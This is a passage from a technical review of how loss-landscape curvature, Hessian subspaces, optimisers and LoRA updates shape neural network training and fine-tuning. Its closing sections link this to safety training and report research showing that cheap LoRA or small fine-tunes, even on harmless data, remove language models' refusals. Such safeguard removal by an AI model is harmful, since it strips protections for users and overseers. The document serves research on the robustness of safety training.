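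The dominant subspace does help at the beginning of training. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, switched a digit classifier to dominant-only updates after 30 steps, and its loss kept falling until about step 50. Bulk-only updates were slower in this phase. In the valley picture, the weights start high on a wall, so moving straight down it lowers the loss until they reach the bottom.

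### Large steps without noise

Weights can also stay on the walls without noise. Song and colleagues trained the digit network by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, for which the stability threshold 2/η is 20. As the sharpness reached this threshold, the overlap rose sharply and stayed near 1. At step 2,500 they split the updates as before. Dominant-only updates again failed to lower the loss, while bulk-only updates worked as well as full ones.

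In this regime, each step overshoots the valley floor and lands about as high on the opposite wall, so movement in the steepest directions hardly changes the loss. On an exactly quadratic loss, any further rise in sharpness would make the swings grow without limit. In real networks the swings stay bounded, which Song and colleagues attribute to self-stabilisation, a mechanism described by Damian, Nichani and Lee. In this mechanism, growing swings push the weights towards regions where the walls are less steep, and this damps the swings.

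An earlier paper, *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022), measured separately how each part of the step changed the loss in this regime. On average, steps along the dominant part of the gradient raised the loss or barely changed it, though the effect varied widely. Steps along the bulk part consistently lowered the loss by similar amounts.

Song and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat regions of the loss. It moves a short distance uphill along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Once the sharpness came near this method's own stability threshold, the updates lay almost entirely in the dominant subspace. As before, the bulk part of the updates reduced the loss and the dominant part did not.

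### A step-size limit for each part

Deng and colleagues turned the valley argument into a condition on the learning rate. For a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, they work out when a single step can be expected to lower the loss if it uses only the dominant or only the bulk part. With just one direction in each part, the condition is that the learning rate must be below

(2/a) / (1 + v/s)

where a is the curvature in that direction, s is the squared slope and v is the variance of the noise in the slope. Without noise, this is the familiar limit of 2/a. Noise lowers the limit, most of all where the slope is small.

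In the two-weight example, the x direction has a = 1000. At the typical distance of 0.023y, s is about 526y² and v is 10,000y², so v/s is 19 and the limit is 0.002/20 = 0.0001. Dominant-only updates make no progress because the learning rate in use is exactly this limit. If x is closer to zero than usual, the slope is smaller, the limit drops below 0.0001 and a dominant-only step is expected to raise the loss. The limit for the y direction is about 0.32. With x at its typical distance, a dominant-only step therefore raises the expected loss at any learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.32, while a bulk-only step lowers it.

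Deng and colleagues prove that such a window exists whenever the squared overlap is below a critical value, which approaches 1 as the gap between dominant and bulk curvature widens. The critical value also depends on the size of the gradient. Late in training, when the loss is close to its minimum, the actual overlap can exceed the critical value, and the order of the two limits then reverses. Their explanation therefore applies while a network still has much to learn, as the networks at 53% and 69% accuracy did.

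They also derive that, for small steps and equal noise in all directions, the squared overlap eventually settles at roughly the dominant eigenvalues' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. Simulations with 500 weights and 50 dominant directions agreed with this. The wider the curvature gap, the closer the overlap came to 1 and the less it fluctuated.

Equal noise in all directions would not produce a high overlap in a real network, where bulk directions far outnumber dominant ones. Suppose a network has ten eigenvalues of 50 and 90,000 eigenvalues of 0.01. The dominant eigenvalues add up to 500 and the others to 900, so the overlap would settle at only about 36%. However, Dimlioglu and colleagues cite evidence that the variance of SGD noise in a direction grows at least in proportion to the curvature there. If it is exactly proportional, each eigenvalue is squared in the formula, so the sums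 become 25,000 and 9 and the overlap settles above 99.9%. The high overlap in real networks thus probably depends on the noise being concentrated in the steep directions, as well as on their steepness.

### Momentum and Adam

If progress comes from the bulk, a good optimiser should move the weights further there for the same gradient. Song and colleagues measured this with an effective learning rate for each subspace, defined as the distance a step moves against the gradient's component in that subspace, divided by the length of that component. This is the learning rate plain gradient descent would need to move equally far. The table gives averages for the Transformer over its first 1,000 steps, with full-batch gradients.

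| Method | Nominal learning rate | Effective rate, dominant | Effective rate, bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

The loss fell faster when the effective rate in the bulk was higher, but it showed no such relationship with the dominant rate. The dominant rate of 0.0004 for Adam with momentum is an average of positive and negative values with a standard deviation of 0.0101, so the exact ratio between the optimizer's two rates means little. The gap was also smaller in other networks. With the same optimizer, the dominant and bulk rates were 0.036 and 0.73 in the digit network, and 0.0046 and 0.080 in the convolutional one.

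Momentum has this effect because it adds up past gradients. With β = 0.9, a slope that stays the same builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten times its original size, while a slope that changes sign at every step shrinks to about half. In the digit network, momentum raised the bulk rate from 0.01 to 0.1005. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) illustrates the same behaviour. With β = 0.9, the swings across the valley die down and the weights move along the river, whereas without momentum the weights keep swinging. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which enlarges steps where gradients are small.

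As a result, the steps of these optimisers do not lie mainly in the dominant subspace. In the digit network, the steps' unsquared overlap with that subspace ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 for SGD with momentum and from 0.05 to 0.5 for Adam. Projecting the steps onto the dominant subspace still stopped the loss from falling.

### Scaling the two parts separately

Optimisers differ in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate what each subspace contributes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, kept the optimiser the same and rescaled either the dominant or the bulk part of its step. They trained a two-layer Transformer with two million weights on SST2. After 4,000 steps of SGD, they began multiplying the chosen part by a factor between 0.1 and 3.

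Changing the dominant factor hardly affected the speed of training, but large values caused frequent spikes in the loss and small values smoothed it. Changing the bulk factor affected speed markedly, and tripling the bulk part made training much faster. Tripling both parts, which is the same as tripling the learning rate, made the loss diverge. The dominant subspace therefore limits the learning rate, even though a higher rate in the bulk subspace would speed up training.

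Zhou and colleagues built a training method, BSFA, on this result. It halves the dominant part of each step and multiplies the bulk part by two to four. On two image classifiers, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, SGD with momentum reached the same test accuracy after 50 passes through the data with BSFA as it did after 200 without it.

Finding Hessian eigenvectors took about ten seconds per update even for the small Transformer, so for larger models BSFA estimates the steep directions as those in which recent steps varied most. It does this on the grounds that weights swing back and forth most where curvature is highest. On the small Transformer, this estimate took 0.12 seconds and recovered nearly the same subspace. With it, BSFA needed about half as many steps as AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to train language models of 72 million and 134 million weights. For the smaller model, training time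 fell from 10.7 to 5.9 hours and the final loss was slightly lower, but peak memory rose from 10.2 to 18.2 gigabytes per processor, or to 11.5 with a compressed version. For these language models, BSFA calculated the directions block by block, and the speed-up alone does not establish that they were the leading eigenvectors of the full Hessian.

BSFA reduces the dominant part of the update but does not remove it, because training without it can diverge. Zakarin and Singh trained networks from scratch with bulk-only updates. At a learning rate of 0.01, a fully connected network reached between 37.6% and 39.6% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, depending on the settings, against 39.7% for SGD. At higher rates, bulk-only training often diverged, with sharpness climbing instead of levelling off and the gradients growing with it. Song and colleagues also found that bulk-only updates raised sharpness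 faster than SGD did, and that dominant-only updates lowered it.

Shrinking the dominant part of each step makes training smoother because it raises the curvature at which the swings start to grow. If that part is scaled by α, a step multiplies the distance to the floor, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a, by 1 − αηa. Halving α from 1 therefore raises the threshold from 2/η to 4/η. Setting α to zero removes the swings, but it also removes the only force that returns the weights to the floor and, if self-stabilisation works as Damian and colleagues describe, the mechanism that curbs rising sharpness.

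Favouring the bulk part may also hurt generalisation. When Zakarin and Singh tried many combinations of the two factors, more weight on the bulk part lowered the training loss, but the runs with the best test accuracies emphasised the dominant part.

### Small subspaces in which networks do train

Other experiments show that training can succeed in very few of a network's directions, although these results could suggest that it needs nearly all of them. Song and colleagues mention one in which a small ResNet learned CIFAR-10 inside a subspace of just 15 dimensions, with no loss of test accuracy. That subspace was found by recording the weights during an ordinary run and taking the directions in which they moved most. In the two-weight example, this procedure would pick the y axis, because y covers a long distance while x bounces within a narrow band. The Hessian's leading eigenvector is the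 x axis, so the two methods produce small subspaces that are perpendicular to each other.

AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, start from Hessian eigenvectors but choose among them differently. At each point they calculate what share of the gradient's squared length lies along each eigenvector, whatever its curvature, and keep the smallest set whose combined share reaches a chosen threshold. The set changes during training. They tested the method on networks that learn to solve four standard equations of physics, including the heat and wave equations. Training inside the chosen subspace matched training in the full space, as long as the method searched for a suitable step length each time.

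The threshold has to be very close to 1. In the two-weight example with noise, y accounts for only about 0.2% of the gradient's squared length, so a threshold of 99% would keep only x and training would stall. A threshold of 99.9% would keep both. Searching for the step length also helps because it avoids overshooting, so the weights can settle on the valley floor, where the gradient points along the floor. AliAhmad and Shukla compute every eigenvector of the Hessian, which works for studying small networks but would be impractical for large ones.

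*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) defines the "bulk" differently from Song and colleagues and reports results that appear to contradict theirs. Training confined to the bulk fails, and training confined to its complement works as well as normal training. The paper studies the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. A singular value of 2 means that training doubles a small shift in the initial weights along some direction, and a singular value near 0 means that training nearly erases it. For a network with 4,810 weights that learned to read small images of digits, about 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. The bulk is the span of the corresponding directions, along which training leaves a shift almost unchanged.

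Adding a third weight, z, to the two-weight example shows how both results can hold. If the loss does not depend on z, training never moves it, and any shift in its initial value remains unchanged. The corresponding singular value is 1, so z belongs to the bulk of the Jacobian. Full-batch training for 20,000 steps shrinks a shift in y to 14% of its initial size and a shift in x to practically nothing, so neither x nor y belongs to the Jacobian's bulk. The bulk subspace of the Hessian contains both y and z because both have low curvature. Song and colleagues found that learning happens along directions like y, while Belrose and Scherlis found that it cannot happen along directions like z.

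Directions like z are inert only for data similar to the training set. When Belrose and Scherlis shifted the trained weights along the Jacobian's bulk directions, predictions on ordinary test digits barely changed, but predictions on colour-inverted digits and on white noise changed much more.

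## What curvature looks like in large language models

Song and colleagues worked with networks that had two to ten classes, and the number of classes gave a natural size for the dominant subspace. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If every token acted as a class, the dominant subspace could have tens of thousands of dimensions. But some tokens are far more common than others, and Liao and Kyrillidis's approximation weights each class in proportion to its size. The eigenvalues might therefore shrink gradually, with no clear boundary between steep and flat directions.

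Developers also rarely train language models with plain SGD. Most have used AdamW, though several recent large models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon, a newer optimizer. With either optimizer, the gradient's direction poorly predicts the direction in which the weights move.

Curvature is also harder to measure in large language models. Software finds Hessian eigenvectors by multiplying the Hessian by a series of vectors, sometimes hundreds of them, and the fast attention code in modern training systems often cannot compute the second derivatives this requires. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies of sharpness have therefore been limited to models with up to around 10 million weights.

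### Gradient and update in a small Llama

In *AMUSE*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 124-million-weight model with the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of language models. At a series of checkpoints, they computed the 30 leading Hessian eigenvectors and measured how much of the gradient and of the optimiser's actual step lay in the span of those eigenvectors.

The optimiser was Muon, which keeps a running average of recent gradients for each weight matrix and sets all the singular values of that average to roughly 1, leaving the singular directions unchanged. If the average has two singular values, 10 and 1, the first component accounts for 99% of its squared size before this adjustment and about half afterwards. A weak but steady slope can therefore move the weights as far as a strong one. The singular directions are not Hessian eigenvectors, so the adjustment's effect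 on the overlap has to be measured.

| Vector | Training step | Overlap, unsquared | Overlap, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Muon | 4,000 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Full update, Muon | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient, AMUSE | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Gradient, AMUSE | 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The update's unsquared overlap with the 30 steep directions, out of 124 million, stayed at about 0.01 throughout training. A random vector's overlap would be about 0.0005, so Muon's steps favour the steep directions by a factor of 20. Nearly all the movement still happens in other directions, as it did with Adam in small networks.

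AMUSE is the optimiser that Kim and colleagues built on Muon. It keeps a running average of the weights and computes each gradient at a point between that average and the latest weights. This point moves closer to the average as training goes on. In the valley picture, the average should lie near the floor because swings from wall to wall cancel out. The fall from 0.79 to 0.31 fits this well. On a Llama model with 720 million weights, AMUSE reached Muon's final performance in about two thirds as many steps.

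The gradient figures may be too high as estimates for the whole training loss. Kim and colleagues computed the gradient and the Hessian on the same batch of 256 sequences, so peculiarities of that batch affect both, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues had used the whole training set. This effect is probably weaker for Muon's update, which also contains gradients from earlier batches, and that difference could explain part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.01. Kim and colleagues also scaled the two parts of Muon's steps separately, and the results matched what Zhou, Wang and colleagues had found with SGD, but this experiment used small classifiers, not the Llama.

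### Measuring curvature without the Hessian

Kalra and colleagues were able to study models with up to 7 billion weights because they did not compute eigenvectors. Instead, they measured how long the optimiser's next step could be before it raised the loss.

The procedure starts with the direction d in which the optimiser is about to move and a guess at the learning rate η. The software evaluates the loss at the current weights minus ηd. If this loss is lower than the loss at the current weights, the software doubles η until the loss is higher. If it is higher, the software halves η until the loss is lower. The critical learning rate lies between the last two values of η. The software then repeatedly halves this interval until its ends differ by about one part in 16, and takes the midpoint as the critical learning rate. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by this rate. Each trial requires only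 a forward pass on a batch, and five or six trials are usually enough.

On a quadratic loss with Hessian H and gradient g, the result is

critical sharpness = dᵀHd / dᵀg

For plain gradient descent, d equals g, and the formula becomes an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared length of the gradient's projection onto its eigenvector. In the two-weight loss with eigenvalues of 20 and 1, critical sharpness is 19.95 at (1, 1), where the gradient points almost entirely along the steep axis. At (0.01, 1), near the valley floor, it is 1.73, although the Hessian is the same. A rise in critical sharpness can therefore mean that the loss has become more curved or that the gradient has turned towards directions that were already steep.

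With Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian rescaled the way Adam rescales its steps. When Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style Transformers on web text with AdamW, critical sharpness followed the largest eigenvalue of this rescaled Hessian. Both levelled off while the learning rate was constant and rose when the learning rate decreased.

OLMo-2 7B is an open model trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selective material. Across its public checkpoints, critical sharpness dropped quickly at first and then rose through the rest of both stages. The learning rate was falling during this time, which raises the stability threshold and lets sharpness grow. This is good evidence that the rise in sharpness seen in small networks also occurs in a large language model, though it does not show how many steep directions the model has.

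In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) computed Hessian eigenvalues directly for Llama-type models with 93 and 170 million weights. Sharpness was very low before training, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. Warmup is the initial period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. When the researchers cut it to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, and higher peak rates gave bigger spikes. For peak rates between 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁸, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate, presumably because larger steps are safe only once the landscape has flattened further.

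Zhou, Sun and colleagues present the early flattening as contrary to the progressive sharpening that Cohen and colleagues described. The OLMo-2 results suggest that the two occur at different stages of training, since that model's critical sharpness also fell before its long rise. The learning-rate schedules also differed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues held the rate constant after warmup, whereas a falling rate allows sharpness to rise further. They found that later in training, small batches, which have noisier gradients, lead to wider basins in the loss landscape, while large batches lead to deeper ones. They recommend starting with small batches and enlarging them late in training.

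### Steps that serve one loss and raise another

Kalra and colleagues extended critical sharpness to two losses. The direction d comes from the loss the model is training on, and the software measures how far the weights can move along d before a second loss goes up. On a quadratic loss, this distance is

relative critical learning rate = 2dᵀg₁ / dᵀH₁d

where g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of the second loss. Relative critical sharpness is again 2 divided by this rate. It is high when the second loss curves strongly along d, but also when d hardly lowers the second loss to begin with, so a high value does not by itself show high curvature.

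They used relative sharpness to choose a training mix for OLMo-2 7B. Starting from the pretrained model, they computed update directions for mixtures of mathematics and the original web text, without applying the updates. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative sharpness was about ten times higher for the web text than for the other tasks, so even a small step would have started to undo the pretraining. When the mixture was nearly all web text, the mathematics tasks and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, limited the step size instead. The sharpness curves crossed at around 70% web text, where the model could take the longest step without raising any of the losses.

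To test this, they trained the model on a billion tokens with various mixtures and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose most with little web text and a high learning rate, but MMLU scores fell under those settings. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the prediction. The test covered one model and two benchmarks, and neither benchmark measured refusals.

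*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* splits each training step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a small open model, on mixtures with different shares of new data, then measured both terms while training it on pretraining data alone. The larger the share of new data had been, the more the curvature term contributed to forgetting. Further training can thus erase a fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients of the fine-tuning and pretraining losses do not conflict.

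### Fine-tuning in a few random directions

An older line of work found small numbers of another kind. In 2018, Li and colleagues proposed a way to measure how many free parameters a task requires. They wrote the weights as

w = w₀ + Pz

where w₀ is the starting point, z is a short list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d with which training reaches 90% of the score of full training. If full training gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%.

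In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning pretrained models. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, 207 numbers were enough for recognising paraphrases and 774 for matching duplicate questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. These figures come from a version of the method that also learns a scale for each layer. Without those scales, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 numbers for recognising paraphrases. When they pretrained a model from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of the tasks it was later fine-tuned on fell steadily as pretraining went on.

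These results show that good solutions are plentiful. A random subspace of 207 dimensions can be expected to meet the set of good weights only if that set extends in nearly all the other directions, just as a random line through a room will almost certainly cross the plane of a given wall but miss a given point. The results do not show that fine-tuning takes place in the dominant subspace, because a random 207-dimensional subspace contains, on average, less than a millionth of the squared length of any particular Hessian eigenvector. The 90% target is also lenient on a yes-or-no task, where guessing alone achieves a good part of it.

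### Fine-tuning by random guesses

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models without computing gradients. They used an evolution strategy, which makes several copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies on the task, and moves the original weights towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly. They needed only 30 copies for models with billions of weights, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most millions.

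Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute this to low-dimensional curvature. In their view, improvement is governed by a small set of steep directions whose number does not grow with the model. They also sought to explain why the training reward often rises, peaks and then falls when the settings stay fixed. They reproduced this pattern with a quadratic reward in 128 dimensions, 16 of them steep. The weights soon reach their best values along the steep directions, and then random drift along the many flat ones slowly lowers the reward.

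This appears to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that lasting progress comes from the flat directions. But steps taken only along the steep directions do help at the very beginning of training, and those directions may matter in the same way at the start of fine-tuning.

To test their idea at scale, Liang and colleagues made 240 random perturbations of each of several Qwen2.5 models, open models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They calculated the expected improvement on three reasoning benchmarks from picking the best of N perturbations. The gains levelled off when N reached 30 to 40, regardless of model size.

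This is weak evidence about curvature, because the gains would level off in much the same way for every model size even if the reward had no curvature. The effect of a random perturbation would then follow a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Half of all perturbations would help, and the best of 30 would on average lie 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.2 for the best of 50. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns of this kind arise generally, and they did not measure full Hessian spectra.

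In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often this improved the score on a task by at least a given margin. The proportion of successful perturbations rose steadily with model size, but most of them improved one task and made others worse. Drawing 5,000 random perturbations, keeping the best 50 and choosing each answer by a vote among the resulting models roughly matched standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation, although some of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

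A rough calculation connects these counts to curvature. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every weight, the gradient g changes the loss by a random amount of typical size σ‖g‖, while curvature raises it on average by ½σ² times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Helpful perturbations are common when the gradient's effect is larger. The trend Gan and Isola found could therefore mean that total curvature shrinks relative to the gradient in bigger models. The trend does not show whether that curvature is concentrated in a few directions or spread across many.

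Helpful perturbations also become rare once fine-tuning is under way. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 perturbed copies per step. At first, many copies beat the unperturbed model. Partway through training, every copy was worse, yet the unperturbed model kept improving. Adding noise to the untrained model left the average score almost unchanged, but the same noise clearly lowered it after 100 steps.

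Curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, because random vectors in so many dimensions have nearly the same length and nearly the same average curvature along them. The differences between the scores therefore still reflect the slope. Averaging then removes most of the harm. In this experiment, each copy differed from the original by about 0.001 per weight, while the averaged step moves each weight by about 0.00009, or 11 times less. The harm from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times smaller. If the scores contain no noise, the averaged step still moves 0.0005 in the right direction along the gradient, while a single copy typically moves 0.001 in either direction.

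Dailey and colleagues confirmed parts of this account. The same perturbations tended to score relatively well at different noise levels. Smaller noise produced better copies but slower learning. Moving toward only the best copy, with its perturbation scaled down to the usual step size, worked less well than averaging. Evolution strategies therefore do not depend on finding improved models near the current one, which removes one reason to infer low-dimensional curvature from their success.

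### A subspace that changes with the sample

*No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) examines GaLore, a method that saves memory by projecting each weight matrix's gradient onto its leading singular directions (128 in most of the experiments) and running Adam only in that subspace. GaLore recomputes the subspace periodically, on the assumption that it drifts slowly. When Thomas trained Pythia-1B, each new subspace was almost perpendicular to the old one, with a distance between 96.7% and 99.6% of the maximum.

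Most of the subspace's apparently rapid rotation is sampling noise. Thomas took a pretrained model with 160 million weights, split a single batch in half and computed the directions from each half. With no training in between, the two sets were already 72.5% of the maximum distance apart, compared with 74.2% across a full interval between updates. On average, only about 39 of the 128 directions were the same in both halves.

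Small changes in the data can reshuffle the gradient directions around GaLore's cutoff of 128 because the singular values have no gap there. Up to about 20 directions hold half of the gradient's squared norm, but after them the singular values decline so smoothly that neighbours near the 128th differ by about 0.5%. Larger batches help little because the weak directions contain real signal as well as noise. Thomas found the same pattern in ten language models. In the Pythia family, the number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 in the model with 70 million weights to 21 in the model with 6.9 billion. GaLore still works because whichever 128 directions it picks contain about 70% of the gradient's squared norm.

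These are singular directions of one matrix's gradient, not Hessian eigenvectors, so the result does not contradict the persistence that Gur-Ari and colleagues reported. Thomas regards the small reproducible core as consistent with their finding. But the result makes the choice of cutoff important. In a ten-class classifier, the cutoff falls at a visible gap in the Hessian's eigenvalues. Kim and colleagues used 30 eigenvectors for their Llama, which does not correspond to any number of classes. Unless there is a gap after the 30th, the last few could change from batch to batch. A protection method that freezes a fixed number of "important" directions would face the same problem.

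### Models after safety training

Most of these measurements come from models that had not yet had safety training. Kim and colleagues studied pretraining, and the OLMo-2 checkpoints date from before the model learned to refuse requests. The Qwen models had learned to follow instructions, but the researchers tested them on tasks such as arithmetic and puzzles, not on refusals.

Two studies concern the curvature of safety behaviour rather than that of the loss a developer is fine-tuning on. Springer and colleagues computed Fisher spectra on safety data. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss on harmful content keeps its geometric structure after fine-tuning with LoRA or other methods, and infers that safety behaviour has shifted to less influential weights instead of disappearing.

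None of these studies reports how much of a large safety-trained model's fine-tuning gradient lies in the dominant subspace of its own training loss. They also don't report whether such a model still learns when it takes only the bulk part of each step. The gradient alone would not be enough to predict the effect on safeguards, because the optimiser's steps can point mostly in other directions.

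## Low-rank updates and the removal of safeguards

LoRA trains two thin matrices instead of the model's weights, so even plain gradient descent does not move the model along the gradient of its weights. Attackers have used LoRA to remove refusals from large models at little cost, and developers have used it to add them. A low rank limits these changes less than one might expect, and the arithmetic of LoRA's first training step shows why.

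### LoRA's first step

Take a weight matrix W with n inputs and m outputs, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. In full fine-tuning, the first step of gradient descent changes W by −ηG. LoRA freezes W and trains B and A in W + (α/r)BA. By the chain rule,

gradient for B = (α/r) GAᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) BᵀG

B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero and only B moves. After one step, B equals −η(α/r)GAᵀ. Multiplying this by (α/r)A gives the change in the weights:

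change in W = −η(α/r)² GAᵀA

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) show in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that if the rows of A have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, LoRA's first step is the full fine-tuning step projected through A, apart from a scale factor. This is because multiplying by AᵀA then projects each row of G onto the span of A's rows.

The projection acts only on the input side. For an input x, the update adds (α/r)BAx to the output, a term that depends on x only through the r numbers in Ax. B can map those numbers to any direction in an r-dimensional space of outputs, and training can choose that space freely. The rank limits how many features of the input the update can depend on, but not how large its effect on the output can be.

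For example, let G have rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and let α/r = 1. If A is the single row (1, 0), the change is −η times a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (6, 0), which has 36% of G's squared length. If A is (0.6, 0.8), the direction that both rows of G share, the change is exactly −ηG. If A is (10, 0), the change still has rank one but is 60 times as long as the full fine-tuning step.

LoRA normally starts with a random A, which on average keeps a share r/n of the gradient's squared length. At rank 8, this is about 1% in BERT-base, a small language model with matrices 768 wide, and 0.07% in GPT-3. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) makes the same calculation for the part of BERT's activations that separates the classes in a labelling task. A random eight-dimensional subspace captures about 1% of that part, whereas the eight directions in which the activations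 vary most capture up to 84%.

A larger learning rate can make up for much of the lost length. Biderman, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, recommend a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the size of the change depends mainly on the scale factor α and not on the rank.

### Low rank and high curvature

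A low-rank step need not lie in the dominant subspace of the training loss. Suppose the gradient points along one dominant eigenvector of the Hessian, and a random A keeps 1% of the gradient's squared length. Only 1% of the projected step's squared length then lies along that eigenvector. The other 99% lies in directions that depend on the random choice of A, and most of it is probably in the bulk because steep directions are rare. Some LoRA variants choose A from the gradient instead, which can keep the step much closer to the original gradient.

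Researchers also measure curvature with respect to A and B, which differs from curvature with respect to W. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports the largest Hessian eigenvalue with respect to A and B in Qwen3. Five alternative initialisations of the two matrices all gave higher curvature at the start of training than ordinary LoRA.

The scale of A alone can produce such a difference. Making A ten times as large makes the loss 100 times as curved with respect to B, so the largest stable learning rate for B is 100 times smaller. At a given learning rate, the larger A also makes the first change to W 100 times as large, so the first change to W is the same for both versions of A at each version's largest stable rate. This may partly explain why ordinary LoRA matches many of its variants once each has its own best learning rate, a result that Subedi and colleagues cite.

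After the first step A also moves, but slowly, because its gradient is proportional to B. For small steps, *LoRA-GA²* (2026) therefore treats the total change as the sum of the full gradients, projected through the starting subspace. In the classification runs of Subedi and colleagues, the overall size of A stayed within 5% of its initial value early in training, although A could have rotated without changing size. Their method starts A from the directions in which activations vary most. It beat ordinary LoRA in 29 of 30 tests on BERT with few labelled examples, but the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, so a random starting subspace matters most when there is little data to correct it.

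### What full fine-tuning changes

In full fine-tuning, the gradient G is a sum of rank-1 pieces, one for each token position in the batch. A large batch can therefore produce a high-rank step, and later steps add more pieces. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on computer code and counted the singular directions needed to account for 90% of the squared size of the weight change. After 250 million tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with further training.

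Much of that rank may be unnecessary. They obtained similar singular values by adding small random noise to a weight matrix, and note that low-rank solutions may exist even if full fine-tuning does not usually find them. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise would have a stable rank of about 1,000, at least ten times what Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured in most layers after full fine-tuning on refusals. Their refusal training therefore produced an update far more concentrated than noise, though still far from rank one.

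LoRA also changes the structure of the weight matrices in a way that full fine-tuning seldom does. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared each matrix's singular vectors before and after training. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. In their main tests, they looked for intruders among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values.

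A vector can be unlike every one of a matrix's original singular vectors even though together they span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them, and a random direction is nearly as dissimilar. If training adds a rank-1 piece in such a direction, and its singular value is larger than any already in the matrix, the new direction becomes approximately the leading singular vector.

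LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. Freezing LoRA's matrix A and training only B sharply reduced the number of intruder dimensions in RoBERTa, which suggests that multiplying two trained matrices helps create them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then measured forgetting in RoBERTa as the rise in loss on text like its pretraining data. Across training runs with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, but no significant relationship with accuracy on the new task. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

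They also tested the effect of shrinking the largest intruder dimension in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, shrinking it to 30% of its size undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. At rank 16, the same change undid 46.5% of the forgetting but lowered accuracy by 15%, so intruder dimensions sometimes carry part of the new skill. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar size made forgetting worse.

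Intruder dimensions are singular vectors of a weight matrix, which need not be directions of high curvature for any loss. They could plausibly contribute to the loss of safeguards, but the experiments did not test this, since they measured language modelling and general knowledge rather than refusals.

### Removing refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that very little training could undo a model's safeguards. They did this through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, without access to the weights, and confirmed the result on Llama 2-Chat 7B. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken safety.

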